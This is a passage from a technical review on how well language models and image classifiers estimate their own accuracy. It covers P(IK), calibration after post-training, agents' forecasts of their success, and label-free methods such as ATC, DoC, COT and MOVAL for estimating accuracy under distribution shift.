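Kadavath et al. (2022) trained models to predict whether they could answer a question before answering it. For each trivia question, they generated 30 answers and recorded the share that were right. They then added an output to the model and trained it to predict that share from the question alone. They called this prediction P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer.

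The table shows how well P(IK) worked for the largest model, first after training on trivia alone and then after training on the first four tasks in the table. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

| Task | AUROC, trivia only | Brier, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, four tasks |
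|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 86.4% | 0.151 | 87.3% | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 92.8% | 0.194 | 98.7% | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 60.6% | 0.431 | 85.3% | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 68.7% | 0.164 | 88.1% | 0.109 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 62.4% | 0.200 | 75.2% | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, the model's forecasts distinguished very well between arithmetic questions it could and could not answer, but their overall level was wrong. Its Brier score on these questions was more than four times as high as after training on arithmetic too. On story completion, nearly all its forecasts were low whether or not its answer was right, and forecasting 50% every time would have scored better.

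The forecasts on new tasks were mostly too low, so unfamiliar tasks do not always make a model overconfident. On GSM8K, which neither version had trained on, adding the other three tasks to the training improved both scores but changed underconfidence to overconfidence, so a user could not have corrected for the error in advance.

P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each model predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, so P(IK) probably measures more than general difficulty. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of later work, describes conflicting findings about how well language models assess themselves. It is still unclear whether the ability is general or specific to particular tasks.

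### The effect of post-training

Kadavath and colleagues mainly studied models that had only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict the next token of existing text. Post-training, which comes next, teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. OpenAI reported that on part of a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4's token probabilities closely matched its accuracy after pretraining but matched it much less well after post-training. The two versions were about equally accurate on average on a separate set of multiple-choice exams, so the loss of calibration probably did not come from a loss of knowledge.

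*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) proposes that a model's calibration depends on its training loss. The pretraining loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. Some forms of post-training instead reward preferred answers, which does not train the model to keep its probabilities accurate. The paper compares three versions of the open model Mistral-7B. The pretrained version and one fine-tuned on example answers were fairly well calibrated. The third, trained further on comparisons between better and worse answers using direct preference optimisation (DPO), was significantly miscalibrated.

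These measurements concern the probability of an answer's meaning, summed over all the ways of phrasing it. Post-training can therefore damage the calibration of agreement among repeated answers, as well as that of word probabilities. Step-by-step reasoning can damage it too. The theory predicts calibration when the model's internal state determines the probability of each possible answer before it starts writing, which can fail to hold when the answer depends on reasoning the model has yet to write.

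Post-training can improve calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compares versions of Qwen3, a family of open models, before and after post-training. The post-trained versions had lower ECE and higher AUROC with all three methods of measuring confidence and across model sizes. Post-training procedures vary, so their effect has to be measured for each model.

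Some of the calibration lost in post-training is easy to restore when the test data are familiar. Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature of 2.5 largely restored a post-trained model's calibration on three tests. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a method that uses a pretrained model as a reference and needs no labelled answers. The method reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 21.2% to 7.0%.

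A temperature that works on one kind of question may fail on another. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on multiple-choice questions, mostly about science and medicine. The table compares the models' ECE without scaling, with a temperature fitted on a general question-answering dataset, and with one fitted on questions from the same multiple-choice collection.

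| Model | No scaling | Transferred temperature | Matched temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 17.8% | 25.1% | 2.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 5.8% | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11.2% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 33.5% | 27.4% | 5.6% |

The matched temperature helped all four models, but the transferred temperature made two of them worse. The two temperatures worked almost equally well for OLMo, but finding this out required labelled multiple-choice questions.

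### Stated confidence in recent models

*ConfidenceBench* (July 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 leading models on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer generally did better, but newer models did not always do so. Two models had better Brier scores than the human tester, while several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states a confidence to match.

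*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026) reported that models working as question-answering agents routinely stated 90% to 100% confidence but were right far less often. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated confidence in that range for almost all its answers. Anthropic's Fable 5 stated a wider range of confidence levels, which at least allows a user to treat some answers with more caution than others.

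On an unusual task, confidence can also rank wrong answers above right ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (October 2026) tested whether six models could identify a teenager's writing. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to being right or higher on wrong answers than on right ones. The models that made the most severe errors stated 73% to 88% confidence in them. They appear to have treated an informal style as a sign of youth. Such a cue can determine both a model's answer and its confidence, so the most misleading texts produce the most confident mistakes. People who reviewed only the low-confidence answers would check the wrong ones, and temperature scaling would not correct the ranking.

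### Forecasts of success by agents

Language models increasingly work as agents, taking many steps and using tools to complete a task. An agent that forecasts its own success could save money or prevent harm by stopping an attempt that is likely to fail. Barkan, Black and Sourbut tested such forecasts in three experiments in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (December 2025).

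In the first, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, then attempted the tasks separately. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most ranked the tasks better than chance, tending to give higher estimates to the ones they later solved. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to rank better, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. The researchers switched off extended reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved a task in its hidden reasoning before giving its estimate.

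In the second experiment, each model received nine work contracts, one at a time, and could accept or decline each one. It earned $1 for each accepted task it completed and lost $1 for each one it failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. A model that predicted its successes perfectly would accept only the solvable half and earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

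The models saw the result of each contract they accepted and could see the whole history, but after eight contracts their average forecasts were all still above 50%. Some models did change their decisions. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and made roughly nothing. The Claude Sonnet models that improved did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts, and they became only a little better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. All the models made approximately rational choices given their own estimates, so their poor decisions came mostly from the estimates.

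In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real bugs and feature requests. They could make up to 70 tool calls per problem and gave a new forecast after each one. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the forecasts to improve as the models learned more about each problem. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on problems they would solve, but their confidence also rose slowly on problems they would fail, so an early gain in AUROC later disappeared. Only four of the ten models ranked problems significantly better with their forecasts after the attempt than with those after the first step. Models with extended reasoning did no better than those without it.

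*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) found larger gaps on harder problems. Three models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to several files. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success and could read the code but not run it. It gave its estimate before the attempt in one version of the experiment and after reviewing the finished work in another. In a further version, it was told to look for bugs in the finished work before estimating.

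| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast after ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 62% | 53% | 64% |
| AUROC after ordinary review | 58% | 51% | 55% |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 55% | 57% | 64% |

Gemini's forecasts before the attempt were even higher, averaging 99%. All three models seemed to rank tasks slightly less accurately after seeing the finished work, but with only 100 tasks, the differences in AUROC are too small to be reliable. In one example, an agent initially estimated a 45% chance of success because the solution required a setting whose exact name it could not look up. It raised the estimate to 82% after reading a plausible but wrong solution.

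Asking the agents to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points and lowered expected calibration error from 42% to 30% for GPT and from 37% to 24% for Claude. Kaddour and colleagues then checked whether the agents had found real problems or had only become more pessimistic. GPT's estimates fell by 12 points on failed tasks and 11 on successful ones, so the request mostly made it more pessimistic. Gemini's fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8, which suggests that these two detected some of the faults, though those differences were not statistically significant.

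Claude's forecasts during its attempts show that agreement between average confidence and accuracy can be misleading. Its average forecast was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% after three quarters. Its actual success rate was 27%, so average confidence probably matched accuracy at some point in the second half before falling below it. But AUROC was only 52% at both of the later checkpoints, so the forecasts distinguished successful attempts from failed ones barely better than chance. Confidence fell by 46 points on successful attempts and 38 points on failed ones, so falling confidence did not signal failure.

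A model can usefully rank unsolved problems by how likely it is to solve them. In November 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*). After an audit removed 13, the model attempted the other 87, and its forecasts ranked the outcomes with an AUROC of 71.4%. The model had already excluded the conjectures it thought it was unlikely to settle, so this AUROC measures only how well it distinguished among those it considered promising.

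### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can also reward a model for accurate confidence. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, June 2026) trains a model to state one confidence before it reasons and another after it answers. The model attempts each problem several times. The first confidence should match the share of attempts that succeed, and the second should match whether that particular answer is right. The reward falls as the squared error of each confidence grows, and a further reward for correct answers stops the model from simply giving wrong answers with low confidence.

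The researchers trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 maths problems. They tested the second confidence on new maths problems and on three kinds of question that the confidence training did not include.

| Questions | 7B accuracy | 7B ECE | 30B accuracy | 30B ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 78.0% | 2.8% | 81.7% | 2.2% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 38.2% | 9.3% | 58.0% | 2.5% |
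| TriviaQA (trivia) | 63.0% | 8.2% | 57.0% | 11.1% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 5.0% | 29.6% | 4.9% | 39.9% |

The larger model adjusted its confidence well on GPQA, where its accuracy was 24 points lower than in maths. The small calibration errors imply that its average confidence was at least 19 points lower. On SimpleQA, the method didn't lower confidence enough. The model was right on one question in twenty, but its average confidence may have been as high as 45%. The same model trained only for correct answers did much worse, with an ECE of 94.2% and an average confidence of probably about 99%.

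One comparison method, which trained the 30B model to state its confidence only before reasoning, shows why good calibration on familiar questions is not enough. On maths, the model's ECE was 2.3%, almost as good as CALIBER's, but its AUROC was 50.8%, close to chance. On each of the other three datasets, its accuracy and ECE add up to about 80%. The simplest explanation is that the model stated about 80% confidence regardless of the question, which was nearly right for maths but 76 points too high on SimpleQA.

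Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two training targets, training the confidence before reasoning to predict a single answer and the confidence after reasoning to predict the average. For the 7B model, the swapped version was slightly better calibrated on maths, with an ECE of 2.4%, but its ECE on SimpleQA was 52.9%, against 29.6% for the original. A developer choosing between them on maths problems alone would have picked the version that transferred worse.

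Jin and colleagues instead developed CALM, which trains a model to spread its probability more evenly while still answering correctly. They trained the four models from the temperature experiment on general questions and tested them on the multiple-choice ones. ECE fell for all four, to between 3.8% and 10.5%, but Mistral's accuracy also dropped, from 59.8% to 51.6%. For OLMo, the transferred temperature worked better than CALM.

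Training CALM on the same kind of question as the test did not reliably help. Mistral's expected calibration error was 25.3% after such training, compared with 8.2% after training on general questions, and Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern for Llama. CALM lowers confidence without using labels to decide by how much, so its good results under shift may depend partly on whether the reduction happens to be the right size for the new questions. CALM also transferred between two sets of questions with free-form answers, cutting the average calibration error from 8.5% to 6.7%, although OLMo did not improve.

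BASC, the method proposed in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, is meant to provide the benefits of agreement without a hundred answers per question. The language model answers each of several hundred unlabelled questions twice, and the researchers record whether the two answers match. A small additional model learns from these records to predict agreement using the language model's internal state. A final step adjusts the predictions to match the observed rate of agreement. The language model then needs to answer each new question only once.

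The ECE was 4.6% for maths and 11.9% for factual questions when the new questions came from the same dataset, but rose to 9.5% and 15.7% when they came from a different dataset of the same general type. The higher maths figure was barely better than the 10.1% for unadjusted token probabilities in the same test. A simpler version, which only adjusted the token probabilities, had an ECE of 14.0%, worse than no adjustment. Agreement among 100 fresh answers had an ECE of 3.5% on maths and 14.1% on factual questions in these tests, about the same as before. This method isn't fitted to earlier data, so it has no correction that a change of dataset could make outdated. Its remaining errors on factual questions are consistent with models repeating the same wrong answer, a weakness that BASC can inherit.

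Another option is to keep adjusting the model while it is in use. Hedna and colleagues monitored how spread out the model's token probabilities were and treated a sustained rise as a sign of new material. Their system then briefly trained the model to bring its stated confidence closer to the corrected P(True). In a test of four small models on 2,000 questions that moved from maths to general knowledge, science and common misconceptions, this reduced ECE by 56% to 78% without any labels. However, the researchers had chosen models whose corrected P(True) was already better calibrated than their stated confidence. If a new task made P(True) misleading, the procedure would train the model towards the wrong confidence, and detecting this would require some labelled answers.

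## Estimating accuracy from adjusted confidence scores

A model's average confidence often misstates its accuracy on new data, but it tends to fall when accuracy falls. Several methods use that fall, together with labelled source data, to estimate accuracy better. They leave the model unchanged and need no labels for the target data, only the model's outputs on it.

### Three estimates from the same confidences

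Suppose a classifier is right on eight of ten labelled validation images, and we want to estimate its accuracy on ten unlabelled images from another hospital. Here are its confidences, in descending order.

| Images | Confidences (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | 99, 97, 95, 92, 90, 85, 80, 70, 60, 55 | 82.3% |
| Target | 98, 93, 90, 88, 75, 64, 62, 58, 55, 52 | 73.5% |

The simplest estimate is the average confidence on the target, 73.5%.

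*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) proposed the difference of confidences (DoC), which estimates target accuracy by subtracting the fall in average confidence from the validation accuracy. Confidence fell by 8.8 points, so the estimate is 80 − 8.8 = 71.2%. Subtracting the 2.3 points of overconfidence measured on the validation images from the target's average confidence gives the same result.

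Average thresholded confidence (ATC), the threshold method of Garg and colleagues, sets a threshold so that the share of validation images with confidence below it equals the validation error rate. Here the error rate is 20%, so two of the ten validation images must fall below the threshold, and a threshold of 65% works. Five of the ten target images have confidence above 65%, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 50% on the target.

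ATC gives a much lower figure in the example because many target images lie just below its confidence threshold, and ATC counts how many images fall on each side of the threshold but ignores how far they are from it. Suppose there are ten images. If one image's confidence drops from 70% to 64% and crosses the threshold, average confidence falls by 0.6 points but the ATC estimate falls by 10. If another's drops from 99% to 75% and stays above the threshold, average confidence falls by 2.4 points but the ATC estimate doesn't change.

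Each estimate is right under a different condition. Average confidence is right if overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out on the target. DoC is right if the classifier is as overconfident on the target as on the validation images. ATC is right if there are as many wrong answers above the threshold as right answers below it. The threshold is chosen to make these counts equal on the validation images, but they may differ on the target.

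ATC does not need confidence to have the right level. If we replaced every confidence with its square, the threshold would move too and the estimate would still be 50%. But ATC needs enough validation data to locate the threshold. In the example, any threshold between 60% and 70% fits the validation images, and a threshold of 61% would give an estimate of 70% instead of 50%. With thousands of validation images, the range of thresholds that fit would normally be very small.

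### How the three compare in tests

Garg and colleagues compared these estimates on image and text classifiers, after temperature scaling on source data. The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap in percentage points between estimated and true accuracy. Entity-30 groups ImageNet categories into 30 broad classes.

| Target data | Average confidence | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
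| ImageNet, natural variants | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 8.5 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 11.9 | 11.1 | 3.9 |
| Amazon reviews by new reviewers | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Online comments about particular groups | 11.0 | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| Entity-30, familiar subtypes | 14.3 | 13.5 | 7.6 |
| Entity-30, new subtypes | 26.3 | 25.4 | 10.6 |

ATC had the lowest error in every row, and it usually also beat an estimate based on disagreement between two networks. DoC barely improved on average confidence here because temperature scaling had already brought confidence close to accuracy on the source data, leaving little overconfidence to subtract.

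New subtypes were hard for every method. An average error of 10.6 points is much lower than 26.3, but still too large for many decisions.

These ATC figures use negative entropy as the score instead of the top probability. Negative entropy is the sum of p × log p over all classes, and it is highest when one class has all the probability. With the top probability, ATC's error was 2.2 points on the natural ImageNet variants and 14.3 on the new Entity-30 subtypes. But on corrupted ImageNet images, the top probability did better, with an error of 2.5 points compared with 4.9 for negative entropy. Someone without target labels would not know which score to choose.

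### When a fixed threshold works

Garg and colleagues also proved that ATC estimates accuracy correctly in a simplified model, given enough source data. In this model, each input has a reliable feature, which always indicates the true class, and a spurious one, which usually does. A linear classifier uses both. The shift changes only how often the spurious feature indicates the wrong class.

In an invented case, the reliable feature counts towards the true class with a strength distributed uniformly between 1 and 5, and the spurious feature adds 2 to whichever class it indicates. The classifier multiplies the total by ten to get the gap between its two logits.

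The classifier is wrong only when the spurious feature indicates the wrong class and the reliable feature's strength is below 2. The strength is below 2 for a quarter of the inputs on which the spurious feature misleads, so if it misleads on 20% of source inputs, the source error rate is 5%.

ATC therefore sets its threshold so that 5% of the source inputs fall below it. These are the misleading inputs with a strength between 1.5 and 2.5, where the two features nearly cancel. The model gets half of them wrong (1.5 to 2) and half right (2 to 2.5). It also gets the inputs with a strength between 1 and 1.5 wrong, but these are above the threshold, and there are exactly as many of them as there are right answers below it.

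If the spurious feature misleads on 60% of target inputs, the error rate and the share of inputs below the threshold both triple to 15%, so ATC correctly estimates 85% accuracy. Average confidence is 97.9% and DoC estimates 93.6% accuracy, because the large logits make the classifier very overconfident. Temperature scaling would correct most of this overconfidence. A temperature of 8.3 makes average confidence match accuracy on the source and gives an average confidence of 86.1% on the target.

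ATC works here because the shift changes how many inputs are misleading but not the mix of strengths among them. Garg and colleagues showed that ATC can overestimate accuracy if the reliable feature's range shrinks. Suppose a different scanner produces fainter images, so the feature's strength lies between 1 and 2. The classifier is then wrong on every misleading input, and its accuracy is 40%. Only half of the misleading inputs fall below the threshold, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 70%.

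### Learning from labelled shifted data

Difference of confidences (DoC) subtracts one point of accuracy for each point of lost confidence, but accuracy often falls faster than confidence, as it did for Xie and colleagues' question-answering model. If we have labelled examples of other shifts, we can measure how much accuracy usually falls for a given fall in confidence.

The usual procedure is to create many corrupted copies of a labelled source dataset, measure the shift and the loss of accuracy on each copy, and fit a line through these points. To estimate accuracy on an unlabelled target dataset, the researcher measures its shift in the same way and reads the expected loss off the line. Weijian Deng and Liang Zheng proposed a version in 2021 that measures shift with the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and spreads of the network's internal features on the two datasets.

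Guillory and colleagues estimated the loss of accuracy from the fall in average confidence. They fitted lines relating the two on corrupted ImageNet images and tested them on natural variants of ImageNet. Averaged over twelve kinds of network, the error was 23 percentage points when they assumed no loss of accuracy, 9.2 when they used average confidence as the estimate of accuracy, 7.2 when they subtracted the fall in confidence from the original accuracy, and 5.0 when they used the fitted line. They reserve the name DoC (difference of confidences) for the fitted version, but most later papers use it for the subtraction.

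A method that works well on corruptions can also do poorly on natural shifts. When Guillory and colleagues fitted the line on some corruptions and tested it on others, the Fréchet distance estimated accuracy as well as the fall in confidence did, and both had an error of 3.9 points. On natural variants, the Fréchet distance did worse than unadjusted average confidence. The fitted line also did not help for a network trained on heavily altered images, probably because corruptions did not affect it in the usual way.

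Accuracy was much harder to estimate on ImageNet-A, a set of deliberately difficult photographs. The fitted line had an average error of 38.9 points, compared with 47.6 for average confidence. Fitting the line on natural variants instead of corruptions lowered the error to 29.3 points, still far too large to be useful.

Garg and colleagues tested whether a line fitted on familiar subtypes would work on new ones. Across four datasets, the line cut DoC's average error from 25.3 to 13.2 points. ATC, which used no labelled shifted data, had an error of 11.9 points, although the fitted line was slightly better on one of the four datasets. Labelled shifts help most when they resemble the shift that occurs, and an analyst often cannot know in advance whether they do.

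### Separate adjustments for each class

A single adjustment can hide opposite errors in different classes. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 validation images "normal" and ten "tumour". Its "normal" answers average 95% confidence and are 93% accurate, while its "tumour" answers average 70% confidence and are 88% accurate. Overall confidence and accuracy are both 92.5%, so no adjustment seems necessary.

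At a new hospital, the classifier answers "tumour" for half of the images. If confidence and accuracy stay the same for each kind of answer, average confidence is 82.5% and overall accuracy is 90.5%. This is the same problem as with the younger and older patients, except that the images are now grouped by the model's answers, which we can see without labels.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with MOVAL, a tool that fits a separate temperature, confidence offset or threshold for each predicted class. MOVAL also offers several confidence scores besides the top probability, and its full version averages the results of three estimators.

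The evaluation of MOVAL covered 6,572 settings across six tasks. Three were classification tasks, with 190 corrupted versions of CIFAR datasets and seven collections of skin images from other institutions. The CIFAR training data was made imbalanced, with the most common class 100 times as frequent as the rarest. Across the three classification tasks, separate thresholds reduced ATC's average error from 4.4 to 3.5 points. The full version of MOVAL had an error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method.

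The skin images are the most relevant test for a hospital. The table gives the average error over the seven outside collections.

| Method | Error in estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average confidence, unadjusted | 20.8 points |
| Average confidence after temperature scaling | 11.0 points |
| ATC with one threshold | 8.3 points |
| ATC with a threshold for each class | 6.0 points |
| Full version of MOVAL | 3.9 points |

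There were only seven collections, and the error varied considerably between them. Li and colleagues also chose a different combination of estimators for each task and measure of performance. A hospital with a new task would have to make that choice without target labels.

Accuracy can also be the wrong thing to estimate, because when tumours are rare, a classifier can miss most of them and still be highly accurate. MOVAL therefore estimates sensitivity, the share of actual cases that the classifier finds, and precision, the share of its positive answers that are correct. On the classification tasks, its estimates were off by an average of 15.8 points for sensitivity and 24.1 points for precision. These errors are smaller than those of earlier methods, but still too large for a hospital to reliably estimate how many tumours a classifier misses.

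The other three tasks involved outlining the heart, the prostate or brain lesions in MRI scans. For these tasks, Li and colleagues estimated the F1 score, which measures the overlap between the model's outline and an expert's. MOVAL reduced the average error of these estimates from 7.1 to 3.4 points for two-dimensional outlines and from 16.1 to 7.7 points for three-dimensional ones.

Separate adjustments only partly protect against label shift. When the target contained only the two rarest of ten classes, they reduced the average error from 27.0 to 21.7 points. The earlier example with the values a and b shows why so much error can remain. On the source, that classifier's confidence was already right for each of its two answers, so MOVAL would change nothing and would still estimate 72.5% when accuracy under label shift was 84%.

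Li and colleagues designed MOVAL mainly for changes of scanner, imaging protocol or site. They advise users to check that labels are defined the same way and that the patients are similar. They say the method assumes that the fitted adjustments also work on new data, and they recommend a small labelled sample when the shift may be severe. Even without labels, users can compare the estimates from the different confidence scores. If these differ greatly, the shift may be too severe for the method.

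### Checking how predictions spread over the classes

How often a model predicts each class can reveal a problem that its confidence does not. If a classifier trained on equal numbers of normal and tumour images labels every image from a new hospital as tumour, something has probably gone wrong, even if its confidence is high.

Confidence optimal transport (COT), from *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport* (2023), estimates error on the target data by pairing each prediction with a class label, using labels in the same proportions as in the source data. It scores each pairing as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that class. COT finds the pairings with the lowest total score and uses their average score as the estimated error.

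Suppose half of the source images show tumours, and the classifier gives four target images tumour probabilities of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%. Average confidence is 75%. COT has to pair two of the images with "normal", and choosing the last two gives the smallest total distance between the predictions and their paired labels. The four distances are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6, which average 0.4, so COT estimates an accuracy of 60%.

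Without the fixed proportions, the lowest-cost pairing would match every prediction with its most likely class, and the estimate would equal average confidence. The constraint can only raise the cost, so COT's estimate of accuracy is never higher than average confidence, as *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (2023) proves. This downward shift usually helps, since average confidence is more often too high than too low. The same paper adds a variant, COTT, that applies a threshold to the pairing costs instead of averaging them.

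COT's weakness is label shift. If three of the four patients really have tumours, the method treats the true difference in prevalence as a sign of error. The first COT paper tested only synthetic shifts and described the method as mostly heuristic. COT's computing time grows with the cube of the number of images, although batches of 2,000 were enough for good estimates.

*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) studies the spread of predictions, or dispersity, more broadly. It recommends the nuclear norm, which combines dispersity with confidence. To compute it, one stacks the model's probabilities for all target images into a matrix, with one row per image, and sums the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the rows extend in different directions.

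With two classes, and scaled so that its maximum is 1, the nuclear norm behaves as follows.

| Predictions | Average confidence | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for each class on every image | 50% | 0.50 |
| 100% for the same class on every image | 100% | 0.71 |
| 100% for one class on half the images, 100% for the other on the rest | 100% | 1.00 |

Converting the nuclear norm into an estimate of accuracy requires fitting a line on labelled shifted data. Deng and colleagues therefore measured how closely each score followed a straight line when plotted against accuracy, using R², which is 1 for a perfect fit. Over four groups of image datasets, the average R² was 0.98 for the nuclear norm, 0.97 for COT, 0.89 for ATC and about 0.86 for both DoC and average confidence.

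A score that is always 20 points too high can have an R² of 1, so a high R² does not imply a small error. A low R², however, means that no fitted line will help much. For ConvNeXt, one of the underconfident networks that Hekler and colleagues studied, R² on corrupted ImageNet images was 0.54 for average confidence, 0.41 for ATC and 0.97 for the nuclear norm. A linear correction of ConvNeXt's average confidence could not have removed most of the error across those corruptions.

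Deng and colleagues also used the scores to rank different models by accuracy on the same unlabelled data. On the new photographs of ImageNet-V2, ATC ranked the models almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99. On tissue images from a new hospital, the correlation for 45 models was 0.77 for the nuclear norm but only 0.11 for ATC and 0.05 for DoC, so choosing among those models by ATC would have been little better than choosing at random.

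Measures of spread can become less reliable when some classes are much rarer than others in the target data. Deng and colleagues found that this happened to the nuclear norm and COT once the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one. Average confidence and DoC remained closely related to accuracy at every level of imbalance they tested. Many medical datasets fall below that 0.4 ratio, so a hospital would need to know or estimate the true class frequencies before relying on the spread of predictions.

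### Using the logits directly

The scores used in all these methods, except some of MOVAL's, are computed from softmax probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. The overall level of the logits may also help predict whether the answer is right. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) estimates accuracy from the logits instead.

ALSA places a set of reference points, called anchors, among the logits of the validation images. Each anchor has a position, a range and a strength. A positive strength raises the estimated chance that nearby answers are right, and a negative one lowers it. Training adjusts the anchors until the estimated chances fit the validation labels. ALSA then estimates accuracy on the target data by averaging the chances over all its images. If an input is too far from every anchor, ALSA gives it a chance of 1 divided by the number of classes,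 the accuracy of random guessing.

ALSA measures distance by the angle between two logit vectors, so multiplying all the logits by the same number does not affect the estimate. This should protect it from the brightness problem described earlier, in which a darker image lowers confidence without changing the answer. However, it also discards any information in the vectors' lengths.

The table gives average errors in percentage points from ALSA's own tests. The last row covers research papers linked by citations, where the target papers came from different years. Its figures are averages over four kinds of network.

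| Target data | Average confidence | DoC | ATC | COT | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (new photographs) | 4.8 | 4.7 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 9.5 | 7.8 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| Amazon reviews, first test set | 3.7 | 2.2 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Digits in an altered style | 13.3 | 13.4 | 13.6 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Office objects in another setting | 38.7 | 34.5 | 41.6 | 11.4 | 7.8 |
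| Research papers from other years | 9.1 | 3.7 | 25.3 | 12.1 | 1.3 |

ALSA was the most consistent method, with an average error of at most 10 points on every dataset, but COT did better on corrupted CIFAR-100 images and ATC did better on ImageNet-V2. COT's large error on ImageNet-V2 may arise because the dataset has only ten photographs for each of its 1,000 classes. With so few, the model's answers will rarely match the expected class frequencies exactly, even when most of the answers are right.

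ATC's results depend heavily on the data. It was the best method on ImageNet-V2 and the worst on the office objects and the research papers. Fitting a threshold can make an estimate much worse than average confidence alone. For three of the four networks that classified papers, average confidence was off by 1.3 to 3.2 points, while ATC was off by 20 to 25.

The same method can also perform differently on the same dataset. ATC's error on Amazon reviews was 1.6 points in Garg and colleagues' tests and almost 6 points in Liu and colleagues' tests. The trained models and test settings probably differed. The researchers in each of these studies also compared their own method with others, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

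### How wrong confidence can still be useful

Badly miscalibrated confidence can still contain a lot of information about accuracy. On the satellite images in Garg and colleagues' benchmark, average confidence before temperature scaling was 33.5 points away from accuracy. Using the same confidences, DoC estimated accuracy with an error of 5.9 points, and ATC with an error of 3.1. Neither method made the confidences more accurate for individual images. The network was already very overconfident on the source images, where the overconfidence could be measured using labels, and most of it carried over to the target images.

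Confidence can thus help estimate a loss of accuracy even when average confidence is far from the actual accuracy, if the relation between confidence and errors is similar on the source and the target, as it was for the satellite images. For the office objects, the shift changed that relation, so the DoC and ATC estimates were still off by 34.5 and 41.6 points, compared with 38.7 points for average confidence.

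## What disagreement with other models reveals

Comparing a model's predictions with those of a second model can reveal errors without target labels. If two classifiers give different answers for the same image, at least one of them is wrong. Frequent disagreement on a new hospital's images is therefore a sign of frequent errors, even if both classifiers are highly confident.

### From disagreement to error

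Suppose two tumour classifiers each misclassify 20% of the images. How often they disagree depends on how many images both get wrong:

disagreement = error of the first + error of the second − 2 × share that both get wrong.

| Images that both get wrong | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 4% (independent errors) | 32% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 0% |

With more than two classes, both answers can be wrong and still differ, but disagreement still cannot exceed 40%.

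Disagreement between two classifiers sets a minimum for their average error. If they disagree on 30% of images, and each image has only one right answer, their average error is at least 15% under any kind of shift. Disagreement doesn't set a maximum, because two classifiers that agree on every image may be wrong on all of them. Estimating accuracy from agreement therefore requires an assumption about how many errors the models share.

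Two networks trained on the same slides may make the same errors. If both learn that a dark stain indicates a tumour, both will fail at a hospital whose slides are darker.

### Averaging an ensemble

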